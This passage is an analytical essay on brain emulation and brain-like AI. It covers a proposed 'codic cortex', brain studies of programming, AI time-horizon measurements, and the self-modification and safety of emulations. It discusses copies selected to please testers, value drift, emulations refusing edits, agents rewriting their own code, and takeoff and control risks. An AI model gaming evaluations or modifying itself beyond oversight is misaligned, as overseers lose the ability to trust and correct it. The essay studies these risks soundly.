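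Byrnes agrees that the brain is probably not the best design for science, but he doubts a better one would make an enormous difference. When people propose improved designs for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. He sees more waste in how the brain compensates for the limits of its materials. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to make up for how slowly neurons send signals. An emulation would have to copy this structure, even though chips send signals much faster.

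Brain size may limit what an emulation can understand, however fast it runs. Sotala cites evidence that larger brains tend to go with higher intelligence among rats, among people and across species. A chimpanzee's brain run 1,000 times faster would probably still be unable to do chemistry, and there may be ideas that a human brain couldn't grasp in any amount of time. If so, an emulation would have to be edited to have a larger brain before it could understand them.

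Eth's ceiling is therefore plausible for a single unedited emulation, but that ceiling could still be very high. Companies would presumably copy the ablest people willing to be scanned, and could run a thousand copies of one excellent physicist. Sotala notes that human organisations can also put many minds to work at once, but they can't make those minds think faster, and they become less efficient as they grow.

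The ceiling matters more when emulations are compared with other AI. Conventional systems have already proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so an emulated mathematician running at human speed might be outclassed from the start. Brain-like AI would be less constrained, because its builders could make the cortex-like part as large as their hardware allowed and could leave out the cerebellum if Byrnes is right about its function.

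## Would a brain-derived system have a natural gift for programming?

A brain's design may be a handicap for programming. Humans evolved a large area of cortex for vision but nothing comparable for computer code, which they have used for only about eighty years. In *What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building such an area for code into an AI.

### A sense for code

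The visual cortex detects edges and combines them into shapes and objects before a person thinks about what the objects are for. Yudkowsky wanted the codic cortex to treat code in the same way. For example, a program may crash if it follows a pointer, a stored reference to a place in memory, without checking that the pointer leads anywhere. A human programmer has to remember to look for this mistake, but a system with a codic cortex would notice it much as people notice that a knife has an edge. It might also perceive larger features, such as how neatly a program divides into separate parts, without preferring neat programs.

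Yudkowsky distinguished a sense for code from the ability to program: "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." Writing a program also takes goals and concepts, which the rest of the mind would have to supply. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, detects some of the same features, but Yudkowsky denied that it had a sense for code, because it isn't part of a larger system that forms concepts. He also denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had a sense for chess. It examined huge numbers of positions without detecting patterns that recurred among them. Kasparov had no chess cortex either, only a visual cortex and the powerful concepts he had formed about chess.

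In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002; published in a book in 2007), Yudkowsky used colour vision to work out what a sensory module for code should extract from a program. Three kinds of colour receptor are too few to distinguish all natural surfaces, which differ in how they reflect light along five to seven dimensions, but they are enough to correct for changes in natural daylight, which varies along only three. A red apple therefore looks red at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense should above all recognise the same thing under different appearances. A sense for code should recognise the same method of calculation written in two ways, as people recognise a tilted chess pawn.

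### One calculation written two ways

His example was the Fibonacci sequence, which begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and in which each later number is the sum of the two before it. Here are two functions in the programming language Python that find the number at position *n*, counting from zero:

```
def f(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return f(n - 1) + f(n - 2)

def g(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
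        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The function `f` calls itself on smaller numbers, while `g` counts upwards. To work out `g(5)` line by line, a reader has to track *a* and *b* as they change from (0, 1) to (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and finally (5, 8), which gives the answer 5. The reader then has to analyse `f` separately and compare the two conclusions. Yudkowsky argues that in all but very small programs, people lose track of the details. They start to reason from what they remember each part is supposed to do instead of from the code itself, so they can easily miss a mistake.

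A system that perceived the structure directly would recognise that both functions produce the same sequence, and would see their differences as easily as we see the tilt of the pawn. Finding `f(30)` takes about 2.7 million calls to the function, while `g(30)` goes round its loop 30 times. A less obvious difference is that, given −1, `f` returns −1 but `g` returns 0. Yudkowsky suggested that a codic cortex might simulate each line on a hundred or so well-chosen inputs and a thousand random ones, which would reveal this mismatch if any of the inputs were negative.

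Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same results, so no module could do this for all code. Yudkowsky didn't want a module designed to work on all code. Human vision works well only on the kinds of image the natural world produces, and he thought a module that handled all possible code equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information.

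He didn't explain how to build the module, and the forum post *Sensory modality for code* shows why that is difficult. It starts from a camera system for robot football, which discards the texture of the robots and keeps their positions. The equivalent for code might replace each group of lines with a box labelled with what those lines do, then group the boxes into larger boxes. The writer got stuck on the labels because, although it's easy to shorten a piece of code, it's hard to separate what the code does from how someone happened to write it.

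Native coding capacity here means an ability to perceive and handle code directly, without relying on general reasoning. Yudkowsky compared human programmers, who lack this ability, to a painter who has no visual cortex and must place one pixel at a time. He called an AI that had it "native to the world of programming" and thought it might program better than people before it matched their general intelligence.

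### What programmers' brains do with code

If people have no sense for code, they should read it with brain areas that also do other things. Ivanova and colleagues (2020) tested this with functional MRI in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*. Twenty-four adults who knew Python read short programs in a scanner and predicted their output. Another 19 did the same in ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. Participants also solved problems with the same content written as ordinary sentences, so the researchers could separate reading code from doing the calculation it described.

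Code strongly activated the "multiple demand" system, a set of frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain that people use for many kinds of difficult task. Of its 20 regions, 17 responded more to Python than to the matching sentences, and 14 did so for ScratchJr. None specialised in code. Language areas responded less to code than to sentences, and no more to ScratchJr than to made-up words.

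Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 expert programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The programmers read real Python functions and, for comparison, memorised functions whose words and symbols the researchers had scrambled. They also did tasks involving logic, algebra, language and attention. Reading code activated frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left, and this activity overlapped most with that produced by formal logic.

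The two studies' findings differ on whether code uses both sides of the brain, probably because the studies used different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared real code with scrambled code, which gives the reader no problem to solve, so their results reflected reasoning about a program as well as reading it. Ivanova and colleagues found that, in Python, the part of the response due to the problem's content was stronger on the left.

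Both results fit Yudkowsky's view that people understand programs by reasoning about them. So does an experiment in *Reasoning with programs in replay* (Veselic, Mohsen et al., 2025), which recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains while they ran programs in their heads. Their performance depended on the program's complexity, and by the end their prefrontal and parietal activity represented the answer.

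The lack of a dedicated code region is weaker evidence than it may seem, though. Functional MRI averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, so the active areas could contain small groups of cells that respond only to code. People also have no evolved region for written words, yet fluent readers usually recognise a word without working through its letters.

### Recycling the logic areas

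The usual explanation for skills like reading is neural recycling, the hypothesis that a cultural invention takes over brain areas that already represented something similar. The alternative is that the brain forms new representations while learning the skill, as artificial neural networks do. *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms* (Liu and Bedny, 2025) compares the two using brain scans of 22 students taken before and after their first programming course, which lasted one semester.

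Before the course, the students read plain-English descriptions of programs, and afterwards they read Python. Both activated the left frontal and parietal areas that people use for reasoning. In both scans, patterns of activity there differed between "for" loops, which repeat a step, and "if" conditionals, which run a step only when a condition holds. The patterns from the two scans also shared information, so the students had apparently connected Python to ideas they already had.

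This is good evidence that a beginner doesn't start from nothing. Anyone who has followed a recipe has met both repetition ("stir it for each egg you add") and conditions ("if it's too dry, add milk"). *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (Rosen, 2025) quotes Bedny as saying that people "might even be born with" the capacity to code. The experiment can't show that the capacity is inborn, because the students had already had about two decades to learn about repetition and conditions in everyday life.

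The language areas also contribute more than their weak response suggests. In *Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code*, the group behind the expert study reanalyzed its scans, training software to tell from the pattern of activity in an area whether someone was reading a "for" function or an "if" function. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Brain area | Correct for real code | Correct for scrambled code |
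|---|---|---|
| **Language areas in the temporal lobe** | 66.9% | 46.7% |
| **Parietal areas that respond to code** | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| **Prefrontal areas that respond to code** | 64.4% | 49.2% |
| **Visual cortex** | 55.5% | 44.4% |

The language areas distinguished the two kinds of function about as well as the reasoning areas did. The software can't have relied only on the words "for" and "if", because the scrambled versions contained the same words and it did no better than chance on them. Half of the real "if" functions didn't contain the word "if". The comparison isn't perfect, since people read the real code for its meaning but only memorised the scrambled code.

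Activity also peaked earlier in the language areas, at about 9 seconds for loops, compared with 15 seconds in the reasoning areas. The researchers propose that the language system first forms a rough idea of the program's meaning and the reasoning system then works out the algorithm. Liu and Bedny treat language as an aid to programming in their poster *Language as “assistive technology” for programming* (2025). The timing goes against a strict version of Yudkowsky's blind painter, because programmers seem to get some sense of a program's structure before they finish reasoning about it.

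### How an emulation would learn to program

An emulation would inherit all of this. If the model included plasticity, someone who had never seen code could presumably learn it after being emulated, by recycling the same logic areas. At 1,000 times human speed, a 15-week course would take about two and a half hours.

An emulation would not have special insight into software just because it runs as software. People are made of cells but still have to study biology to learn how cells work. Even if its operators let it read its own code, an emulation would have to read it as the original person would, a few items at a time.

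The emulation would also make the original person's mistakes. If that person tended to forget about negative numbers, the emulation would probably overlook the difference between `f(-1)` and `g(-1)`.

A partial emulation might be worse at programming than any beginner. If its builders copied the language areas but left out the frontal and parietal regions, it might distinguish a loop from a conditional but be unable to work out the result of either one.

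### How conventional systems learned to program

Today's AI coding systems learned to program without a built-in codic cortex. Developers included code in the pre-training text and then used reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

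METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the result by how long its tasks take skilled people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the system's chance of success is roughly

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" *h* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

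In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, but that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. On METR's original plot, the time horizon had doubled about every four months. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

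The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent progress more impressive, since it has all been at the harder end.

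Success on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee success at a programmer's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on such tasks with data from OpenAI and Google about AI used in their own work. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimated that the best systems could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes and Google's about 9, so the benchmark estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. The gaps fell to 33 and 41 times when he compared the same models on both measures. Part of the difference probably arises because real work includes vague requests and results that no automatic test can check.

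METR found a related weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky expected an AI native to programming to have roughly this imbalance, with more skill at code than general intelligence. He expected the imbalance to come from a module that someone had designed, but it came from training.

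### What is inside a trained model

Training seems to have produced some of the features Yudkowsky had in mind anyway. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a signal inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for many kinds of programming error, including dividing by zero and writing to a null pointer. It responded to errors in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English. When the researchers strengthened the signal while the model processed correct code, the model predicted an error message that the code would not have produced.

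Another signal responded to functions that add numbers, whatever they were named and even when they did the adding by calling a second function. This is a small example of recognising what code does despite differences in how it is written, which is the problem the forum post left unsolved. It doesn't show that the model grasps a whole program at once.

Language models take in code differently from people. They process all the words of a program in parallel, and at each point they can draw directly on everything earlier, so they don't have to hold the program in a working memory of a few items, as people do. But most process each line without using the lines that come after it. On hard problems, coding systems also write out intermediate steps and run the program to see what happens, much as a human programmer would. They seem to combine something like perception with a lot of ordinary reasoning.

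### A difference of training more than of kind

A conventional system is good at programming because it has had far more practice than any person, not because it is a computer program itself. Before training, it can't write a working line of code, and the same kind of network would learn French if its developers trained it on French. An expert who read 1,000 new lines of code every working day for 11 years would have read fewer than three million, while public collections of code contain billions. The model's larger working memory is a difference in design, but it helps with long novels as well as programs.

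If Cannell is right about the cortex, people learn to see too, but so early and so thoroughly that vision feels like a gift. Code has never reached anyone's cortex directly, the way visual signals reached the ferrets' hearing area. Programmers first encounter it through their eyes, years after birth, when much of the cortex is already specialized for other tasks. The brain scans therefore show how a mature brain handles code, but not what a cortex would do if code were among its first inputs.

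To find out whether a brain-like AI would have a natural gift for programming, its builders could feed a cortex-like learner programs and the results of running them from the start, and reward it for code that passes tests. Cannell's and Byrnes's theories both suggest that it would develop detectors for loops, conditionals and common errors without anyone designing them. If so, it would have a native coding capacity that an emulation of an adult brain would lack.

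The best reason for doubt is that a small edit to a program can completely change what it does. If someone replaces `range(n)` with `range(n + 1)` in the second function, `g(5)` returns 8 instead of 5. In a visual scene, by contrast, neighbouring points usually look alike, and an object stays the same when the viewing angle changes slightly. A learning method that evolution adapted to the physical world might work poorly on code. On the other hand, the cortex handles language, where the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and engineers didn't develop today's language models specifically for code either.

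A brain-like AI might also lack the representations of repetition and conditions that people reuse when they learn to program. If those representations depend on innate structure that the builders left out, the system would have to form them from its training. Conventional networks evidently manage this, but with far more examples than a student sees in a semester. If the builders copied the brain's small working memory, the system might recognise every part of a long program at a glance but lose track of how the parts fit together.

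Builders could test for a native capacity by giving the system longer and longer programs, each with one mistake like the mismatch at −1. If it were reasoning line by line, as people do, it would take longer on longer programs. If it perceived code as people perceive a scene, it would often find the mistake almost as quickly in 200 lines as in ten, at least until the program became too large to take in at once.

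## How could a brain-derived system change or improve itself?

Suppose the operators of an emulated neurologist give her a file containing every number in her simulated brain. No living person has had such complete access to their own workings, but she couldn't do much with it, because she wouldn't know which synapses produced a trait such as her impatience. Even reading the file would be impractical. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, so reading the strength of one per second would take her about three million years, or three thousand if she ran at 1,000 times human speed.

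People can improve things they don't understand. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years by sowing seed from the best plants, without knowing that genes existed. If its operators allowed it, an emulation would have far more access to its own brain than people have to theirs, but hardly any more understanding of it. How far it could improve itself depends largely on whether it could do so without that understanding, as the farmers did with wheat.

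Learning French would also change an emulation's synapses, but through the brain's ordinary rules. Self-modification means changing the parameters, structure or code directly.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The "seed AI" that Yudkowsky described in 2002 was very different from a brain-derived system. It would be designed from the start to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Its programmers would know what each part was for because they had written it. At first the AI would be too weak to redesign much, so it would work on small components whose performance was easy to measure.

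He divided its development into stages on several scales, three of which appear here. An AI could be further along on one scale than another.

| Stage | What the AI understands about its code | What its improvements lead to | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | How to make code run faster without changing its method | Nothing further, once its fixed routines have run out of things to fix | Programmers, who use the AI as a tool |
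| **2** | What simple pieces of code are for, so it can swap one method for another | A few more improvements, at a steeply rising cost in computing | Programmers, though the AI improves a handful of parts |
| **3** | How a method affects simple measures of useful thinking, so it can invent and test new ones | A steady supply of mostly minor improvements | Programmers' creativity, though the AI does much of the work |
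| **4** | How the parts together produce intelligence, so it can add a new mental process | Sometimes a cleverer AI, which can see improvements it couldn't see before | Both, though the programmers are better at it or have more time |

Yudkowsky ended his list before the obvious next stages, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers. He noted that AI researchers generally considered the subject taboo.

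He also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, since each discovery makes further discoveries easier but the brains making them have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the mind doing the improving gets better too. An emulated scientist who reads journals improves only weakly, like any scientist. If she edited her own cortex and became better at editing it, that would be strong self-improvement.

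### A brain as spaghetti code

Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place breaks something in another. Yudkowsky attributes the tangle to evolution, which never cleans up earlier designs. DNA's 64 three-letter codes specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so several are redundant. Reassigning one of them to a new amino acid would make new kinds of protein possible, but it would also alter existing proteins throughout the body. Preventing that would take millions of simultaneous corrections, which evolution can't make but a programmer could make in software with search and replace.

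Part of an emulation would be simple, though. The program that updates its neurons could be as short as the two equations in the fly model. The complexity is in the trillions of numbers that the program works on, so programmers could make the program faster without changing the mind. In a 2008 exchange included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson predicted that makers of emulations would take many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He thought they would easily make it several orders of magnitude more efficient, and then find further gains much harder.

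Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could simplify an emulation without understanding how the mind worked. He added that anyone who could do so without driving the emulation insane could also make it cleverer. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed. His answer is convincing because a simplification is easier to check than an enhancement. Engineers can compare a simplified emulation's behaviour with the previous version's, but they have no cleverer version to compare an enhanced one with.

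In the same exchange, Shulman described what happens when the emulations are themselves the engineers. Let *s* be the researcher-years of work done so far on improving emulations, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

The result depends on how quickly efficiency (*e*) rises with accumulated work (*s*). If doubling *s* also doubles *e*, each doubling of *s* takes as long as the one before. If it raises *e* by only 41%, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If it quadruples *e*, each doubling takes half as long. Nobody has data on which case would apply to emulations, and the answer could change as the easy improvements ran out.

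### Drugs, global settings and extra neurons

The simplest way to alter the mind itself is to change a setting that affects the whole brain, but the effects can be drastic. In the earlier example from the fly model, neuron C fired only when spikes from A and B arrived together, because each spike supplied about 4.3 of the 7 millivolts C needed. If an engineer made every synapse two-thirds stronger, one spike would be enough. C would then pass on every spike it received instead of detecting coincidences, and neurons all over the brain would change in the same way. In an emulated person, the result might resemble an epileptic seizure.

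Smaller adjustments would be safer, but if a slight change to one setting made people cleverer without any drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. The best settings to change are therefore those that evolution kept low for reasons that don't apply to software, such as saving energy.

Simulated drugs would be more selective than real ones. Shulman suggests that emulations might develop "digital nootropics", software versions of drugs that improve thinking. A forum thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, points out that engineers could set how much transmitter each neuron releases and how many receptors each cell has, even in patterns that genes never produce. They could treat one region without affecting its neighbour, then undo everything by restoring a saved copy. But this works only if the emulation includes the chemistry the drug acts on. An emulation that represents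 each synapse only by a number for its strength has no receptors to adjust.

Receptors also help determine what feels pleasant, so engineers could change what an emulation enjoys. Yudkowsky jokes that if people could edit their own source code, they would enjoy the treadmill and turn down their boredom at tax time. An emulated accountant, and especially her employer, might welcome less boredom at tax time. But after that change, her friends' knowledge of what used to bore her would no longer help predict her behavior.

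Adding neurons would be easier in an emulation than in a living brain, because the new cells wouldn't need a blood supply and no immune system would reject them. They would still have to be connected into the tangle of fibres between brain regions, a problem the forum thread describes. They would also hold no learned information at first. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, an added patch might eventually become useful, much as the ferrets' hearing area learned to process visual input. Those ferrets were newborns, however, and an adult brain might adapt less well.

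Brains can cope with large losses. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children can still walk and talk. An emulation might therefore survive a lot of clumsy editing, but that doesn't mean the editing would improve it.

Engineers could also leave the brain unchanged and connect it to other software. A fast link to a database or a mathematics program would be like a very good calculator, and operators could disconnect it if it caused trouble. According to the forum thread, with enough such links it makes more sense to judge the abilities of the brain and its software together. The original person's abilities would then be a poor guide to those of the combined system.

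### Keeping the best of a thousand copies

Hanson assumes that engineers would find only a few useful tweaks to emulated minds, partly because a random change to a complicated machine usually makes it worse.

Hanson also has a historical reason for doubting that self-improvement will be sudden. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools. His team introduced the mouse and was years ahead in networked computing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He expects redesigning minds to be similar, with the easy gains coming first.

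The opposing argument is that engineers can keep a change that works without knowing why. Salamon says that "if evolution can try variations, so can we", and that operators could copy a successful version across all their hardware at once. The forum thread describes hypothetical automated experiments on thousands or even billions of altered brains.

Evolution produced human intelligence through selection, without any understanding of how intelligence works, but it took many generations. Yudkowsky puts the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans at five million years, which is about 250,000 generations of 20 years each. Operators of emulations would have far fewer rounds of selection, though each round could be much more severe than any in nature.

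Severe selection has side effects. Suppose engineers make 1,000 copies of an emulated scientist, alter each slightly at random, and keep the one with the most research ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the copies typically differ.) Suppose also that, among the altered copies, ability has a weak negative correlation of −0.2 with concern for others. The winner's expected concern, compared with the average copy's, is then

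−0.2 × 3.24 ≈ −0.65 standard deviations

The winner cares less about people than roughly three-quarters of the copies do. This is value drift, because the engineers selected for ability and never meant to change how much the scientist cared about people. If they altered each winner in 1,000 new ways and selected again, five rounds would reduce concern by more than 3 standard deviations, assuming the spread and the correlation between ability and concern stayed the same.

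The correlation is invented, and the real one could be positive. An edit that damages a brain will probably harm both its reasoning and its relationships, so throwing out damaged copies could improve both. The standard deviation here also measures only the differences the edits produce, which could be much smaller than the differences between people. But even with no correlation, concern would drift, because each winner would add its own random change. After ten rounds, it would typically be about 3 standard deviations from where it started, in either direction.

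Engineers could reduce the problem by testing for concern as well. If they considered only copies with at least average concern, the best scientist among them would still be about 2.8 standard deviations above average in ability, so little ability would be lost. But this assumes a perfect test of concern. If the test correlated only 0.5 with real concern, the chosen copy would still tend to care slightly less than the average copy. Repeated selection would also favour copies that were good at working out what the testers wanted to see.

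Shulman suggests having earlier versions of an emulation check how each change affects its motivation. This seems sensible for small changes, but after many rounds the earlier versions would be judging minds much cleverer than themselves. Salamon, who thinks emulation could make advanced AI safer, warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

### How AI systems help to build their successors

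The AI systems that companies have built resemble Salamon's tangled brain more than Yudkowsky's seed AI. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of weights that nobody wrote, just as an emulation would consist of short equations and trillions of synapse strengths. Given a file of its own weights, a language model would have about as much trouble working out what to change as the emulated neurologist would.

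AI systems can help to improve AI without reading their own weights. They write the code that trains new models, run experiments and keep what works. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people wrote the company's code until 2023. Over the next two years they used chatbots for short snippets, and then coding agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" for a further step, in which AI could build its successors entirely by itself.

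Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remained involved and the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. This looks like Yudkowsky's third stage on the scale of who drives progress.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is much less than Anthropic's full version of recursive self-improvement, so the two statements may not conflict.

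Anthropic's own research seems to have sped up more. METR had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

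Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the increase at under half, compared with METR's 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive but computing stayed the same, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast. It would be four times as fast if computing quadrupled too. Researchers still need hardware to find out which of their ideas work, no matter how quickly they come up with them.

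The public evidence is also mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined successive records for efficiency in training a small language model and a small image classifier. AI had contributed to both sets of records by August 2026, but neither showed a clear change of pace like those in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The note calls this "somewhat of a puzzle".

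Researchers have also built programs that edit themselves. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version was not possible until language models could act as capable agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) made the idea workable by replacing proof with testing. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them rewrite their own programs, tests the results on coding tasks and adds the working versions to the archive. The archive lets the system return to older versions that a simple search for the best score would have dropped.

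The agents improved their tools and working methods, as an accountant might by writing herself better spreadsheets. Their score on SWE-bench, which tests how well they fix real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model's weights never changed, so the higher score doesn't show that the model became more intelligent. The agents also couldn't edit the rule for choosing which of them to modify next.

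Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while it works. Another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which brings it closer to strong self-improvement.

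### What would still be harder for an emulation

An emulation could use many of the same methods. It could write itself better tools, and its operators could keep an archive of saved versions. But changing the emulated brain itself would be harder than changing a conventional network.

Engineers train conventional networks with calculus. One pass backwards through the network shows, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. This requires the network to respond smoothly to small changes, and spiking neurons don't. In the fly example, a single spike would not make neuron C fire if every synapse were 1% or even 50% stronger, but it would if they were 65% stronger. An engineer trying small changes would get no hint that a larger one would have an effect. Engineers can get round this in several ways, such as replacing the sudden jump with a smooth curve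 during training. Lappalainen and colleagues trained a smooth model of the fly's visual system with ordinary methods. But training also needs a precise target, such as predicting the next word, and "become a wiser scientist" is too vague to serve as one.

Conventional networks are tangled inside too, but their developers can train a replacement from scratch by a better method, and few people mind that it isn't the same individual. A team improving an emulated person has to preserve that person, so it must work with the tangled structure it copied. Brain-like AI is closer to a conventional system in this respect, because its builders don't have to preserve anybody's memories. They could change the learning rule or enlarge the cortex-like part and then train a new system. They could also choose smooth artificial neurons from the start.

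Testing altered emulations would be expensive. Suppose it takes a month of a copy's experience to judge its research ability. At five times human speed, that month would take six days, so testing 1,000 copies would take 144,000 hours of running time. At $20,000 an hour, the low end of the 2026 LessWrong estimate for early emulations, one round of selection would cost about $2.9 billion. Developers of conventional systems can try many ideas on small models first. Engineers could test some edits on emulated mice, but those tests wouldn't reveal whether an edit would damage a person's sense of fairness.

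An emulation might also refuse to have its brain edited, just as many people turn down medicines that would change their personality. According to the forum thread, employers would probably prefer altered emulations anyway, because editing could make them more focused on their work. The people most likely to agree would be those who weren't troubled by risk, or by the thought of hundreds of damaged copies of themselves. This would also select for certain kinds of people before any editing took place.

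An emulated researcher who refused to modify herself could still build a mind better than her own. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated ones can design it faster. That AI would not have to be based on a brain.

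## Would brain-derived AI be safer or more dangerous than conventional AI?

A company could build perfectly safe brain emulations and still make the world more dangerous. Emulated researchers might design an AI far more powerful than themselves, or a rival might use some of the company's discoveries to build a brain-like AI without human motives. A comparison with conventional AI therefore has to cover both how each system would behave and what it would lead to.

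### Bostrom's case for emulation, and his doubts

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers three ways emulations might be safer than AI designed from scratch, and finds problems with all of them. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises his reasoning.

One possible benefit of an emulation is that people would understand it better than other AI. Salamon similarly argues that copied people are a relatively known quantity. Bostrom objects that we know much less about how a *modified* emulation would behave, and that engineers could design other AI to be understandable. He still seems right about modification, since even careful selection among altered copies can change what they care about. His hope for understandable AI has held up less well, because the companies that built powerful AI didn't choose designs they understood.

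An emulation might also inherit human values. Bostrom replies that copying those values could require a more accurate emulation than a company needs to make money. An employer would soon notice if an emulated accountant couldn't add up, but might take years to notice that she no longer minded cheating people. He also notes that humans often aren't very nice. That is a good reason not to put one emulated person in charge of everything, but a less persuasive reason to think emulations are no safer than conventional AI. Even quite selfish people usually want the human race to survive, and nobody can assume the same of an AI whose values weren't copied from a human.

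The remaining benefit is a slower "takeoff", the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Emulations might need so much hardware that little would be left for rapid growth, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom isn't sure takeoff would be slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but it would also give rivals more time to catch up with the leader, and he thinks a world of competing powers would probably be worse.

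The reading guide adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt, presumably because a copy that lacks one vital ingredient may not work at all. Researchers who found that ingredient could quickly go from having no emulated people to having as many as their computers could run.

### A second transition

Even if emulations were safe, AI of another design might eventually overtake them. A world that got emulations first would then go through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and one to the more powerful AI, instead of only the second.

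The later transition might be milder if emulations already existed. A new AI would have a smaller advantage over fast, numerous emulations than over living humans, and Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to control an AI that isn't much cleverer than its controllers. The group that developed emulation first might also extend its lead over rivals and so have more time to design the next AI carefully. He concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the total risk of both transitions could be higher or lower than the risk of going straight to AI.

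Eth is more hopeful. He uses Hanson's forecasts to argue that most emulated workers would be smarter, more patient, less prone to mistakes and probably better at coordinating than people today, all of which would help them build AI safely. He also expects people to choose relatively ethical candidates for uploading, because few would want to upload someone much less ethical than themselves.

That might be true of a small public project. But Eth accepts that firms in a competitive economy would choose the most profitable workers instead, and might neglect safety work they couldn't afford. The pool of candidates could also be small, because each would have to accept a scan that destroys the brain.

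### How the order changes the risk

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that going straight to powerful conventional AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation comes first, its arrival carries a 5% risk. If the world gets through that, the later transition to more powerful AI carries a 12% risk, which is lower than 20% because the emulations help. The total risk is

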